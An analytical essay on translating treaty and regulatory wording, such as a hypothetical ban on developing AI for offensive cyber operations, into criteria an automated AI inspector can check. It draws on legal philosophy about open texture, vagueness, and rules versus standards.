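# Translating treaty and regulatory rules into machine-checkable violation criteria

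## What an AI inspector needs from an agreement

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines a party's confidential information and reports only whether that party has broken agreed rules. The parties might be two states bound by a treaty, or a company and its regulator. So far the idea exists mostly in proposals and prototypes, including a September 2025 proposal by the United States for an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. Negotiators write agreements for lawyers and other negotiators, in words like "intended" and "peaceful". Before an AI inspector can apply an agreement, someone has to turn those words into conditions that a machine can check against records, and doing so can change what the agreement forbids.

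Rivals might want such an inspector because, in arms control, anyone close enough to catch cheating also sees things the inspected side wants to hide, and usually works for the other side. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 61 verification mechanisms in two-party arms control agreements and found that in 58 of them the parties inspected each other. Mutual inspection sometimes exposes few secrets. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Watching a gate reveals little about how to build a missile, but an inspector who had to read an AI laboratory's training data and source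 code would learn its most valuable secrets.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that people remember what they see, whereas programmers can write code that retains and transmits only what the job requires, and both sides can inspect that code before it runs. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this by running mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. Harack doubts that the commercial hardware used in such schemes would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

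*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model could do the inspecting. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt (the written instruction it receives), the data that may go in and the answers that may come out. The system keeps no memory afterwards. In one example, the model reads a company's code to tell a regulator whether the company handles customer data safely, and may answer only YES or NO. A working prototype, described in *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, runs an openly available model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that can prove which code it ran. The parties can limit the output to a single bit.

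Zero-knowledge oversight assumes that a suitable public test already exists. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an employer who needs to know whether an employee is "fit to work at heights" without seeing the medical records. The claim to be proved is that there exists a *w* such that *D*<sup>*f*</sup>(*x*, *w*) = 1, where *x* is the AI system's output, *w* is the confidential data, *f* is an outside resource that the test may consult, and *D* is a public test that returns 1 when it accepts. The cryptography protects *w*, but it doesn't supply *D* or show that *D* captures what people mean by being fit to work at heights.

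Work on verifying AI agreements mostly leaves *D* to others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out six separate ways to check what a country's AI chips have been doing, but sets aside the specification of good rules as another important unsolved problem. A proposal in War on the Rocks would have the parties agree in advance on what constitutes a significant breach. That is sensible, but reaching that agreement is most of the difficulty.

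### From text to verdict

The path from a treaty to an inspector's report has six steps: agreed text, chosen reading, formal condition, observable evidence, cut-off, and verdict. In the invented example below, two states sign the sentence in the first row, and a drafting team then produces the rest.

| Link in the chain | One possible version |
|---|---|
| Agreed text | "No Party shall use a declared data centre to develop AI systems intended for offensive cyber operations." |
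| Chosen reading | "Develop" means training that changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour. "Intended" refers to the purpose of the organisation that ordered the training. |
| Formal condition | A training run is a violation if it took place in a declared data centre, changed a model's weights and relied on working attack code as training data. |
| Observable evidence | Job logs, training data and training code from the data centre. |
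| Cut-off | Attack code makes up more than 1% of the training data. |
| Verdict | "Violation" or "no violation". |

Every row looks like a reasonable rendering of the one above it. The last few have nonetheless drifted a long way from the first.

The word "declared" causes little trouble, since a data centre is either on the list a party has handed over or not. "Develop" is vague, with no sharp line between clear and borderline cases. Training a new model from scratch is development. But a team might get a better weapon by connecting a finished model to network-scanning tools and writing detailed instructions for it than by training it for another month. Because that team changed no weights, its work is not a violation under the reading in the table. A broader reading that counts any work on a model would also cover people who test whether a model is dangerous. The Vienna rules, the accepted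 rules for interpreting treaties, guide the choice between such readings but do not always settle it.

"Intended" is harder, because it makes the violation depend on a purpose, which job logs don't record. It is also unclear whose purpose counts (the engineer's, the company's or that of the ministry funding the work) and at what date, since an army can take over a model that a company built for something else. The work itself doesn't reveal the purpose either, because it is dual-use, meaning usable for both permitted and prohibited purposes. Someone who wants to repair a flaw in a program first has to find it, and often writes code that exploits it to prove that the flaw is real, just as an attacker does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. In their words, the inspector's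 question shifts from "is this substance present?" to "is this capability dangerous?"

The drafting team needs a criterion, a condition precise enough that an inspector can decide from available evidence whether it is met. Some rules are already close to this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on violations such as training runs that exceed a set number of arithmetic operations, where the rule includes a unit of measurement. Intent has no such unit, so the team in the table has used a proxy, something observable that the inspector checks in place of what the rule is about. Here, the proxy for a wish to attack is attack code in the training data. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for a hypothetical limit on models specialised for military purposes, which negotiators might express as a restriction on training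 with weapons data. They add that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military uses, and a scheme that monitors only large-scale computing would not cover those uses.

A proxy criterion is over-inclusive when it catches conduct that the rule's purpose would allow, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that the purpose would forbid. The 1% test has both faults. A firm that trains a model to repair software will use thousands of known attacks and land well above the cut-off. A military unit that trains a model on ordinary source code, and relies on the model's general programming skill to carry out attacks, stays below it. Lowering the cut-off catches more attackers but also more repairers, and raising it catches fewer of both.

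The evidence available to the inspector narrows the rule further. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, sketch an automated inspector for laws such as the EU's AI Act. Its required inputs include a system's intended use, which determines which of the Act's rules apply. Someone has to supply that fact. A company selling a product has reasons to describe its use accurately, but a state building cyberweapons would call the work "defensive research". Staff messages and budgets would be better evidence of purpose, but they would also bring in jokes, boasts and funding applications that exaggerate military relevance, none of which the clause forbids.

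The inspector's two cut-offs then add terms that nobody negotiated. One sets how much attack code is too much. The other sets how sure the inspector must be, and Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifying party might accept. Two governments signed a ban, but the inspector enforces it only above 1%, with 90% confidence. A party that knows the published limit can also stay just below it. Harack raises a similar worry that a party that knows the details of a test can prepare for it and keep to the letter of a rule while violating its spirit. He would keep parts of the test secret, but a party that cannot see the whole test also cannot confirm that it matches the agreement it signed.

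Finally, the agreement needs to specify what the verdict contains. A one-bit answer strictly limits how much can leak, but it also leaves out the reasons. The state that receives "violation" does not learn whether the figure was 1.1% or 60%, or how the inspector interpreted "develop". Marino and Lane want their inspector to report at least the provision breached and the dataset at fault, so that a second program can make repairs, though they accept that an inspector run by a regulator may lack the access to give this detail. Baker and colleagues plan for ambiguous findings, with responses escalating from a request for clarification to a demand that the other side pause its computing clusters, but an inspector that can answer only yes or no cannot report that a case is borderline.

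### Encoding the rule or reading the text

Somebody has to carry the clause along this chain, and proposals differ over who does it and when.

In a rule-encoding design, people interpret the rule beforehand, perhaps with a language model's help. They write an encoding, a version of the rule in a formal or programming language, and ordinary software applies it to the evidence. Both parties can read the encoding, dispute the 1% figure and refuse to sign. Harack's claim that people can inspect code "down to the byte" applies most fully to this design. However, the encoding can fail in cases the programmers didn't anticipate. If a new technique lets developers turn a model into an attack tool without changing its weights, the program described above will return "no violation", with no indication that the case was unusual.

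A text-reading design gives a language model the treaty text, or a prompt close to it, and has it judge each case on the evidence. The data-protection example from Shumailov and colleagues works this way. They instruct the model to answer YES only if the company stores private data "in a way that would endanger the customer in case of compromise", without defining "endanger". Such a model could recognise the new technique as development, which is an advantage over fixed code. Treaty-Following AI, a proposal for AI agents that obey treaties, depends on the same ability.

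The model still has to interpret the rule, decide which evidence matters and set a threshold for a violation. It does all this within one judgement, and it may set the threshold differently next time. Shumailov and colleagues concede that human language is too imprecise to guarantee that a request corresponds to any exact mathematical function. This is a serious problem for a treaty, because without an agreed function there is no definite standard for calling an answer wrong. The protocol in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* requires new signatures from both the monitor and the monitored party for any change of scope. This fixes the wording of the prompt but doesn't solve the problem, because two parties can sign the same words while expecting different verdicts.

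Agreements will probably mix code with model judgement. In the auditor-in-a-box prototype, both parties sign a "Plan" that chains together pieces of Python code and calls to a named model. In its worked example, a model checks whether an AI company's monitoring request falls within a published policy. The approved request then runs on the customer's messages, and the result goes through a fixed-code scan for personal data and a further policy check before anything leaves the box. Some early evidence supports dividing the work this way. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that later ones have far surpassed, to check whether the colouring of a graph obeyed a simple rule, it was right only 35% of the time, but it wrote correct code for the same check more often than that. Code suits exact conditions, which leaves the model to interpret the words that are hard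 to define exactly, and these are the most important words in the invented clause.

Some writers would leave the final judgment to people. A Georgetown Security Studies Review article on the bioweapons treaty accepts AI as a support tool but not as an automated arbiter of compliance. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* has inspectors direct AI systems to search company data for potential violations, which then go to further review. Human review leaves interpretation to someone who can explain it, but it also lets a person read the flagged material, and a rival state might have accepted an AI inspector precisely to prevent that.

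### Errors of fact and errors of meaning

An inspector can be wrong about what a party did because of forged logs, missing data or a hidden data centre. Most research on verification aims to reduce these errors of fact. The subject here is errors of meaning, in which the inspector has all the facts right but applies a condition that differs from what the parties agreed.

When the firm trains a repair tool on data containing 2% attack code, the inspector correctly measures 2% and reports a violation because the share exceeds 1%. The mistake is in the 1% condition, so better sensors would not have changed the result. A cryptographic proof would only have confirmed that the test gave that result. Secure hardware can even entrench the mistake by guaranteeing that the same wrong condition runs unaltered every time.

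This distinction affects how parties could correct an inspector. In the auditor-in-a-box proposal's appeals process, the accused party submits evidence the inspector had not seen, and the sealed system judges again. The process rests on the observation that if an alarm is false, exonerating evidence exists somewhere. That is persuasive for an error of fact. But the repair-tool firm may have no missing document to submit, because both sides already accept the 2% and disagree about whether a repair tool is "intended for offensive cyber operations". The proposal also allows the accused to offer a replacement question that the other side agrees is of the same kind. If the other side agrees, the parties have revised their criterion; if it refuses, they are still disputing what the treaty means, which the sealed system cannot settle.

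The same obstacle makes accuracy hard to measure. Marino and Lane want automated inspectors to be accurate and, above all, to avoid passing a system that breaks the law. Measuring this requires test cases with known right answers. When the rule is a numerical limit on training runs, anyone with the records can tell whether a run exceeded it. But under the invented clause, two competent lawyers could label the repair tool differently, and an inspector that always agreed with one would be wrong according to the other.

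## Open texture, vagueness and ambiguity in legal language

Competent lawyers can disagree about a legal text because it is ambiguous, vague or open-textured. A drafting team can deal with ambiguity and vagueness before an inspector starts work. Open texture is harder because it concerns cases that nobody has thought of yet.

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. Suppose a treaty requires each party to declare its "military laboratories and data centres". A party must declare its civilian data centres if "military" modifies only "laboratories", but not if it modifies both nouns.

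Vagueness is the lack of a sharp cut-off, which is the problem with "develop" in the invented data-centre clause. In *No Right Answer?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that invalidates contracts signed by middle-aged people. A fifty-year-old signatory is middle-aged and a twenty-year-old is not, but the meaning of "middle-aged" doesn't settle whether a thirty-nine-year-old is.

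*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate *P* as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether *P* applies to *a*. Shapiro and Roberts borrow the example of "mother" from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. A law that passes citizenship from mother to child is easy to apply when the same woman produces the egg and carries the pregnancy. Once medicine allows two women to share these roles, either could count as the child's mother. The problem arises because users of the word had assumed that the roles went together, not because the word had been vague.

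Negotiators sometimes leave an ambiguity in a treaty on purpose. If one state wants all data centres on the list and the other wants only military ones, they may settle after a month of deadlock on "military laboratories and data centres", because each can decide for itself whether "military" applies to the data centres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a similar idea about legislation. It explains that Andrei Marmor regards lawmaking as strategic speech, in which speakers hint at what they would rather not assert and listeners exploit the uncertainty to interpret the text in their favour. Officials can leave such a phrase unresolved for years, but an inspector's program needs a rule for whether a missing civilian data centre is a violation. The drafting team can choose a reading in a minute, but one state then loses a point it never conceded, and the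 deadlock returns if both states read the code before they sign.

### Waismann's argument

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced open texture in 1945 while arguing that people cannot conclusively verify statements about the world. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, sets out the argument in two steps: verification is incomplete because the definitions of the words involved are incomplete, and the definitions are incomplete because nobody can describe a thing completely.

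Waismann argued that "vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." In one of his examples, people can see an animal next door, stroke it and make it purr, so they call it a cat. If it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, they would have to decide whether to go on calling it a cat, and their past use of the word would not help them. In another example, people define gold by its spectrum, then find a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation. Their definition was enough to separate gold from the other metals they knew, and it left out radiation because nobody had needed to mention it.

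He exempted logic and mathematics, where a definition can fix in advance everything that falls under a concept. A limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run therefore combines a closed concept, the number, with an open one, "training run".

Many philosophers would reject the gold example. On a view associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of gold, so whether a strange new sample counts as gold would be a question for physicists, not for users of the word. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this view, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides science. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. The view also helps more with some treaties than with others. A ban on sarin names a molecule that a chemist can identify, but "weapon" and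 "data centre" are words for things that people make and use, and chemists cannot determine the limits of those words by analysing samples.

A recent paper, *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, argues that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. This criticism has some force against his cat example, where he moves quickly from being unsure what one is looking at to being unsure what to call it. But his argument still holds if one separates the two, because observers could know everything about the gigantic creature's anatomy and history and still have to decide whether "cat" covers it.

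### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers know the problem mainly through an example in Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart said that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate at all, but that it also has a penumbra of debatable cases. Deduction can't settle those cases because it needs the premise "this is a vehicle", which is the point in dispute. Someone has to take responsibility for deciding, and Hart accepted that a sound decision draws on some idea of what the law ought to be.

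Hart later borrowed Waismann's term, but *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that Hart meant something different by it. Waismann had extreme hypothetical cases in mind, whereas Hart was mainly making a policy argument for applying rules in a way that gives judges discretion. A drafting team needs to distinguish the two ideas. In 1958, a town council could have added a line about roller skates, but not about hoverboards, because they hadn't been invented yet.

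In *Garner v Burr*, an English case from the early 1950s, the regulations required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres, and the court had to decide whether a chicken coop on wheels was a vehicle. The magistrates and the Lord Chief Justice disagreed, although they all knew what the word meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the answer might have been different under a statute that taxed vehicles. If so, a drafting team can't write one definition of "vehicle" and reuse it wherever the word appears.

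Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller doubted that the rule against vehicles in the park was meant to exclude it. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller was attacking the rule's core, not just adding another hard case. Fuller thought that people rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that look easy. They exclude a noisy car without a second thought because it would have to go whether the rule protects quiet or safety.

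Fuller's other example applies to automated inspection. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest two men: a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A system that detected sleep perfectly would flag only the passenger.

Still, Fuller's approach needs a purpose that the judge can identify, and rival states may have signed the same treaty for different reasons. One may want to prevent a war, while the other wants to slow a competitor down. They may agree only on the wording, which is a good reason for an inspector to follow it closely, even when the result looks silly to one side.

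Hart and Fuller both relied on their own sense of how people understand rules. Experimental philosophers later asked volunteers, most of them Brazilian, to judge whether rules had been broken. In one study, 200 people judged four scenarios, each about a different rule, such as "no vehicles in the park" or "no sleeping at the station". The researchers varied whether the conduct broke the rule's text, defeated its purpose, did both or did neither. When conduct broke only the text, as Fuller's truck does, the estimated chance that a participant called it a violation was 62%. When it defeated only the purpose, the chance was 22%. Participants with legal training showed the same pattern.

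That favours Hart, but a further study with 364 people found that the preference for text depended on whether participants were also asked about blame. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule, and some also rated whether the person was morally to blame. Among those asked about blame, conduct that broke only the text scored 4.58 for rule-breaking, and conduct that defeated only the purpose scored 3.45. Among the others, the scores were 3.46 and 3.54, which is no real difference. Being asked about blame separately seems to make people treat it as separate from rule-breaking. In related experiments, people departed from the literal text more readily under time pressure than after reflection.

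These volunteers came largely through social media and judged household rules as well as legal ones, so the results are weak evidence about treaty lawyers. They are still a reason for caution when testing an AI inspector against human verdicts, because the "correct" answers could change with the questionnaire.

### Can a fixed criterion preserve an open-textured term?

The argument that it can't has four premises:

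1. Drafters write the criterion before the inspection, as a finite set of conditions on features they have thought to list.
2. The agreement's term has open texture, so there is some possible case in which neither usage nor the facts decide whether it applies.
3. The criterion returns "violation" or "no violation" in every case.
4. A criterion preserves a term only if the two match in every possible case, which includes leaving open whatever the term leaves open.

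A criterion that can only return "applies" or "does not apply" therefore cannot match an open-textured term in every possible case. For any such term, there is at least one possible case in which it is undecided whether the term applies, and the criterion will still return one of the two results.

The easiest premise to change is that the criterion always gives a verdict. Programmers can add a third answer, "refer to the parties". This works for roller skates, because the drafters know they are a doubtful case and can list them for referral. It works less well for Waismann's gold. The strange sample passes every test for gold, and the program does not measure its radiation, so it reports ordinary gold and refers nothing.

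Dworkin would object to the premise about undecided cases, or at least to its relevance. In his example, a statute invalidates "sacrilegious contracts", and Tom and Tim have signed a contract on a Sunday. The community is split over whether that makes it sacrilegious, and hardly any of the legislators thought about the question. Dworkin argues that the contract may still be either valid or invalid in law, because the statute's effect depends on more than its words. To interpret a vague word, lawyers might ask what the legislators would have wanted, or which reading best serves the principles that justify the statute. He also mentions a cruder rule that would settle the case while leaving the word vague, which is to treat a contract as not sacrilegious unless it is true that it is sacrilegious.

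A critic can reply that it may be unclear whether a contract falls in the unclear zone. Dworkin answers that if every statement is true, false or neither, as the critic holds, then a statement that is neither is not true, and the rule applies. He admits that a person applying the rule may still be unsure what to do.

A drafting team could encode the crude rule as "no violation unless the term clearly applies". The inspector would then clear every new technique by default, which would encourage the parties to invent new techniques. Dworkin's preferred test, based on principles, is more attractive, but nobody can apply it before knowing the facts of the case, so the drafters can't write down the answer beforehand even if he is right that one exists. His claim is also about mature legal systems, where he thinks questions without a right answer are rare, and two rivals with a ten-page treaty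 and no shared court have much less to reason from.

Drafting rules in more detail removes doubts about the cases drafters can foresee, but each added word can have unexpected effects. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) gives the example of bees sometimes being legally classed as fish. California's definition of "fish" included invertebrates, and in 2022 a court held that it covered bumblebees. The same paper notes that the difficulty gets much worse as rules move from concrete things like vehicles to abstractions such as justice or bias.

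A better version of this reply relies on precedent. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a paper on building legal AI whose reasoning a program can verify, draws on the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a court has kept a moped out of the park because it has a motor and goes dangerously fast, even though people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation, so a later court must keep out a motorised scooter for the same reason. It must let in a child's tricycle, which poses no such danger. An ambulance brings in a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way. The undecided area shrinks as judges settle real cases, but those rulings come after the rule is made, so a council drafting the rule has none to copy.

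The demand for a match in *every possible* case is the premise I would expect most negotiators to refuse, and with some reason.

Parties to a treaty don't need a criterion that settles far-fetched cases, such as whether an animal that comes back from the dead is a cat. Shapiro and Roberts observe that people generally make a term precise enough for the purpose at hand and leave the rest open. That is enough for a rule banning vehicles from a town park, since hardly anyone designs a machine to get round it. A state that wants a forbidden weapon, however, has an incentive to look for a method the criterion doesn't mention, so the criterion itself can make cases likely that seemed remote when the treaty was signed.

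### What the drafting team can settle in advance

The team can resolve an ambiguity by choosing a reading, provided the parties accept it. It can deal with vagueness by setting a threshold, such as a minimum age or a percentage of training data, though this will give wrong results in some cases on either side. For open texture, it can only arrange who will decide new cases later, how quickly, and whether the decision will apply to past conduct. According to Shapiro and Roberts, ordinary speakers handle a new case by deciding whether the word covers it, letting the word take on several senses, or coining a new term such as "gestational mother". Parties to a treaty can do the same by amending their criterion.

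If the inspector making the later decision is a language model, the choice of model matters, because *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that how broadly a model reads a rule depends on the model as well as the rule.

If the parties keep the decision for themselves, secrecy makes it harder. To judge whether a new way of making attack tools counts as "developing" a system, one party has to learn roughly how the other's method works. The parties could instead argue over an abstract description, such as "any change that makes a model better at breaking into computers", but "better" is vague and "breaking into" is open-textured.

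## Bright-line rules and vague standards in drafting

Negotiators who can't foresee every case still have to choose how much to decide before they sign. Drafters set the content of a bright-line rule, such as "do not drive above 50 miles per hour", before anyone acts, but they leave the content of a standard, such as "drive reasonably", to whoever later applies it to what a driver did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by this timing alone and treats a law's level of detail as a separate matter. A tax code is a long, complicated set of rules, but "drive reasonably" would still be a standard if a legislature added a dozen factors for the court to weigh.

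By this definition, a rule-encoding inspector always applies a rule, even where the treaty contains a standard, because the drafting team has already decided what the standard requires. In the hypothetical data-centre clause, for example, the 1% cut-off fixed the meaning of "intended" in advance. A text-reading inspector decides what the standard requires when it examines the case, much as a court would.

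### Kaplow's cost comparison

Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to research and settle the cases beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because everyone deciding how to act, and everyone judging the act later, has to work out what the standard requires. Which is cheaper overall therefore depends on how often the law applies. In simplified form:

total cost = *D* + *n*(*A* + *E*)

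Here *D* is the cost of drafting, *n* is the number of cases, *A* is the cost of applying the law to one case (including any advice a party takes beforehand), and *E* is the average cost of errors per case. The invented figures below are in thousands of dollars.

| | *D* | *A* | *E* | Total, 10 cases | Total, 50 cases | Total, 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 900 | 2 | 5 | 970 | 1,250 | 2,300 |
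| Standard | 100 | 20 | 3 | 330 | 1,250 | 4,700 |

The rule costs 800 more to draft but saves 16 per case, so it recovers the extra cost after 50 cases. A speed limit passes that threshold quickly because it applies to drivers millions of times a day, but a treaty clause about a rare kind of weapon may never be applied 50 times.

Suppose an AI inspector can apply the standard for 1 instead of 20, and the rule for almost nothing. Each case then costs 4 under the standard and 5 under the rule, and since the standard was also cheaper to draft, it stays cheaper however many cases arise. But this assumes that errors under the standard still cost 3 per case. If laboratories can't predict the inspector's verdicts, some will abandon lawful projects and others will violate the standard unintentionally. If errors then cost 15 per case, the rule becomes cheaper again after about 73 cases. Law & Liberty's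 *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts that computers will reduce this uncertainty, because better legal search and prediction make it easier to see how a court will apply a standard. That is plausible in a country with thousands of decided cases to search, but less so for a new treaty, which has none.

If a rival searches the published rule for gaps, losses from errors under the rule could rise from 5 to 25 per case. With the table's other figures unchanged, the standard then produces a lower total loss for any number of cases. The formula also adds everyone's losses together, which makes sense for a single legislature. Two states are unlikely to agree on a figure for *E*, because a false accusation hurts the accused state while a missed weapon endangers its neighbour.

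Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans, which favours rules. But Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, show that when a state leaves a rule unenforced, it signals fairly clearly that its capacity to enforce is weak, and people can then break the rule to some extent without being punished. Leaving a standard unenforced is a less clear signal, and the uncertainty may keep people complying. The same could happen with inspections. If a laboratory trains on 3% attack code and is told "no violation" under a rule with a 1% limit, it knows that the inspector missed something. Under a standard, the inspector might have seen the code and judged the project harmless.

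### Why a useful rule is sometimes wrong

Better drafting can reduce a rule's errors but can't remove them all. Frederick Schauer explains why in *Playing By the Rules* (1991). According to DeCew's review, a central theme of the book is that rules are "crude probabilistic generalizations", which produce some bad decisions when people follow them.

A minimum driving age of 17 rests on the generalisation that younger people drive badly. It keeps careful sixteen-year-olds off the road but allows reckless thirty-year-olds to drive. If an examiner could ignore the limit whenever a teenager was safe, and refuse anyone older who wasn't, the examiner would be judging only safety and the age limit would make no difference. The rule matters only if the examiner follows it in at least some cases where judging safety directly would give a better result. Schauer calls a generalisation that people follow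 in this way "entrenched".

People may still want such a rule because they don't trust the examiner's judgement. Schauer treats rules as a way to divide power among decision-makers, which explains much of their appeal in a treaty between rivals. A state might accept some false alarms from a 1% test rather than let its opponent, or a model trained in its opponent's country, judge its purposes.

Schauer also described a middle position in which officials follow a rule unless they have an especially strong reason not to. Critics object that an official must examine the whole case to know whether such a reason exists, which amounts to judging case by case while giving rules some extra weight. Inspection software that encodes the rules can avoid this problem because its programmers can limit it to checking two or three listed exceptions. But those exceptions are themselves rules, and they will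 also be wrong in some cases.

### Precision and delegation

Kaplow's comparison assumes that someone is available to apply a standard. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Concept of Legalization* that international affairs often lack anyone in that role. They describe agreements along three dimensions: obligation (whether the agreement is legally binding), precision (how clearly its rules define what they require) and delegation (how much authority it gives third parties to interpret and apply those rules). Each can vary independently.

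The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise and delegated little authority, as was true of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The 1985 ozone convention was also binding and delegated little authority, but it was imprecise. The European Economic Community's original competition rules were binding and mostly vague, but European courts had the authority to interpret them and gradually built up a detailed body of law.

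States mostly interpret their own obligations when a rule is vague and no third party can interpret it. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, undertake to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. Abbott and colleagues write that many treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance, and that this vagueness is usually deliberate. But a more precise rule is not necessarily stricter. Drivers who normally go at 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. Likewise, a laboratory that had avoided attack code altogether might treat a 1% limit as permission to use 0.9%.

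Negotiators can also use precise rules to restrain whoever interprets them. At the 1998 talks on an international criminal court, the United States asked for precise definitions of each crime because it wanted to avoid a broad delegation of authority. *The Concept of International Delegation* therefore notes that precision, a mark of high legalization, may indicate low delegation.

An automated inspector that encodes the rules would suit the old American and Soviet pattern, since both governments could approve the interpretation before the program ran. An inspector that reads the treaty text and applies the words "intended for offensive cyber operations" would resemble European competition law, with a language model in place of the courts. That would be a large step for states whose predecessors left human third parties little to decide, though a smaller one if the model's verdict only obliged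 the parties to meet and discuss the case.

### Machine-made directives

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predicted that technology would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands for all possible situations. When a person faced a legal choice, the machine would select the right command, which they call a micro-directive, and send it to that person. A traffic light that responds to traffic is an early version. The driver sees red or green and doesn't need to know how the signal was calculated.

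Casey and Niblett also apply the idea to what they call self-driving contracts, which are closer to treaties. The parties agree only on broad objectives, and a machine turns these into specific terms at the time of performance, using information that became available after signing. Under a data-centre treaty of this kind, a laboratory would submit its plan for a training run, and the machine might approve the run on the condition that one of the datasets is left out.

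Such a machine needs an exact objective. If its only objective were to minimise road accidents, it would set every speed limit at zero, and if two states gave it only the objective of preventing cyberweapons, it would forbid all training. Somebody has to decide how much risk of an attack tool is worth accepting to get a repair tool, and express that judgement as a number. A legislature can set an ordinary speed limit without saying how it values time against safety. The two authors have since acknowledged that disagreement about a law's purpose is likely to be the biggest obstacle to their scheme. They suggest that a machine could instead learn to predict what past judges would have decided. A new treaty has no such decisions to learn from, and in any field where the machine replaced the judges, there would be no new ones.

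The scheme improves public notice in one way, because a laboratory gets a definite answer about its own plan before it acts, but it makes longer-term planning harder. A ministry building a data centre needs to know what it may run there in five years, and it can't learn that from a catalogue that keeps changing. Neither state can easily tell whether the machine treats both alike, since each command depends on confidential facts. A laboratory could also submit hundreds of variations of a plan to find the most dangerous one the machine would allow. To prevent this, the machine could commit to its directive in advance but reveal it only after the laboratory had acted. The laboratory would then have to obey the general goal without knowing where the line was, and would lose the clear instruction that made the scheme attractive.

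When a machine turns a standard into specific directives, the standard stays in force only if someone can still use it to challenge them. Standards often harden into rules even without machines, as judges settle one kind of case after another. In *Rules Against Rulification*, Coenen (2014) examines the US Supreme Court's instructions to lower courts not to let this happen. He argues that the Court should use these instructions sparingly because they exclude lower courts from lawmaking, which makes it harder for the Court to refine its own standards. But when judges harden a standard, a later court can still return to the original wording and hold that an earlier court misread it. A machine's directives replace the standard if they are final, but not if a laboratory can argue before human arbitrators that a directive is inconsistent with the treaty.

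*A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* objects more broadly that computer code removes the flexibility of legal language, and that most efforts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail, just as attempts to replace all standards with rules have failed. This objection applies more to a catalogue of commands written in code than to an inspector that reads text.

### Drafting devices that mix the two

Negotiators have older ways of combining rules with standards. The table applies four of them to the data-centre clause, using invented wording.

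| Device | Possible wording | What an inspector could check | What it would refer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| List plus catch-all clause | "No Party shall train a model on the programs in Annex A, or otherwise develop AI systems intended for offensive cyber operations." | Whether any listed program appears in the training data | Suspicious work that uses nothing on the list |
| Rebuttable presumption | "If attack code exceeds 1% of the training data, the Parties shall presume an offensive purpose unless the developing Party shows otherwise." | Whether the share exceeds 1%, and whether the party has submitted evidence in reply | Whether that evidence is convincing |
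| Safe harbour | "A Party complies if it trains only on attacks for which a public repair exists." | Whether every attack in the data has a public repair | Any project that fails the test, because failing it is not in itself a violation |
| Amendable technical annex | "Annex B lists the methods that count as development. The Parties shall review it every six months." | Whether a laboratory used a method in the current annex | Methods that the annex doesn't mention |

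According to Abbott and colleagues, the drafters of the European competition rules banned a list of harmful agreements they could identify in advance, such as price-fixing between firms, and added a general ban on agreements that distort competition. The chemical weapons treaty likewise pairs lists of chemicals with a general prohibition. The European Court could decide what the general competition ban covered. In a treaty without a court, each state would decide for itself what a general ban covered, and the inspector could enforce little beyond the list.

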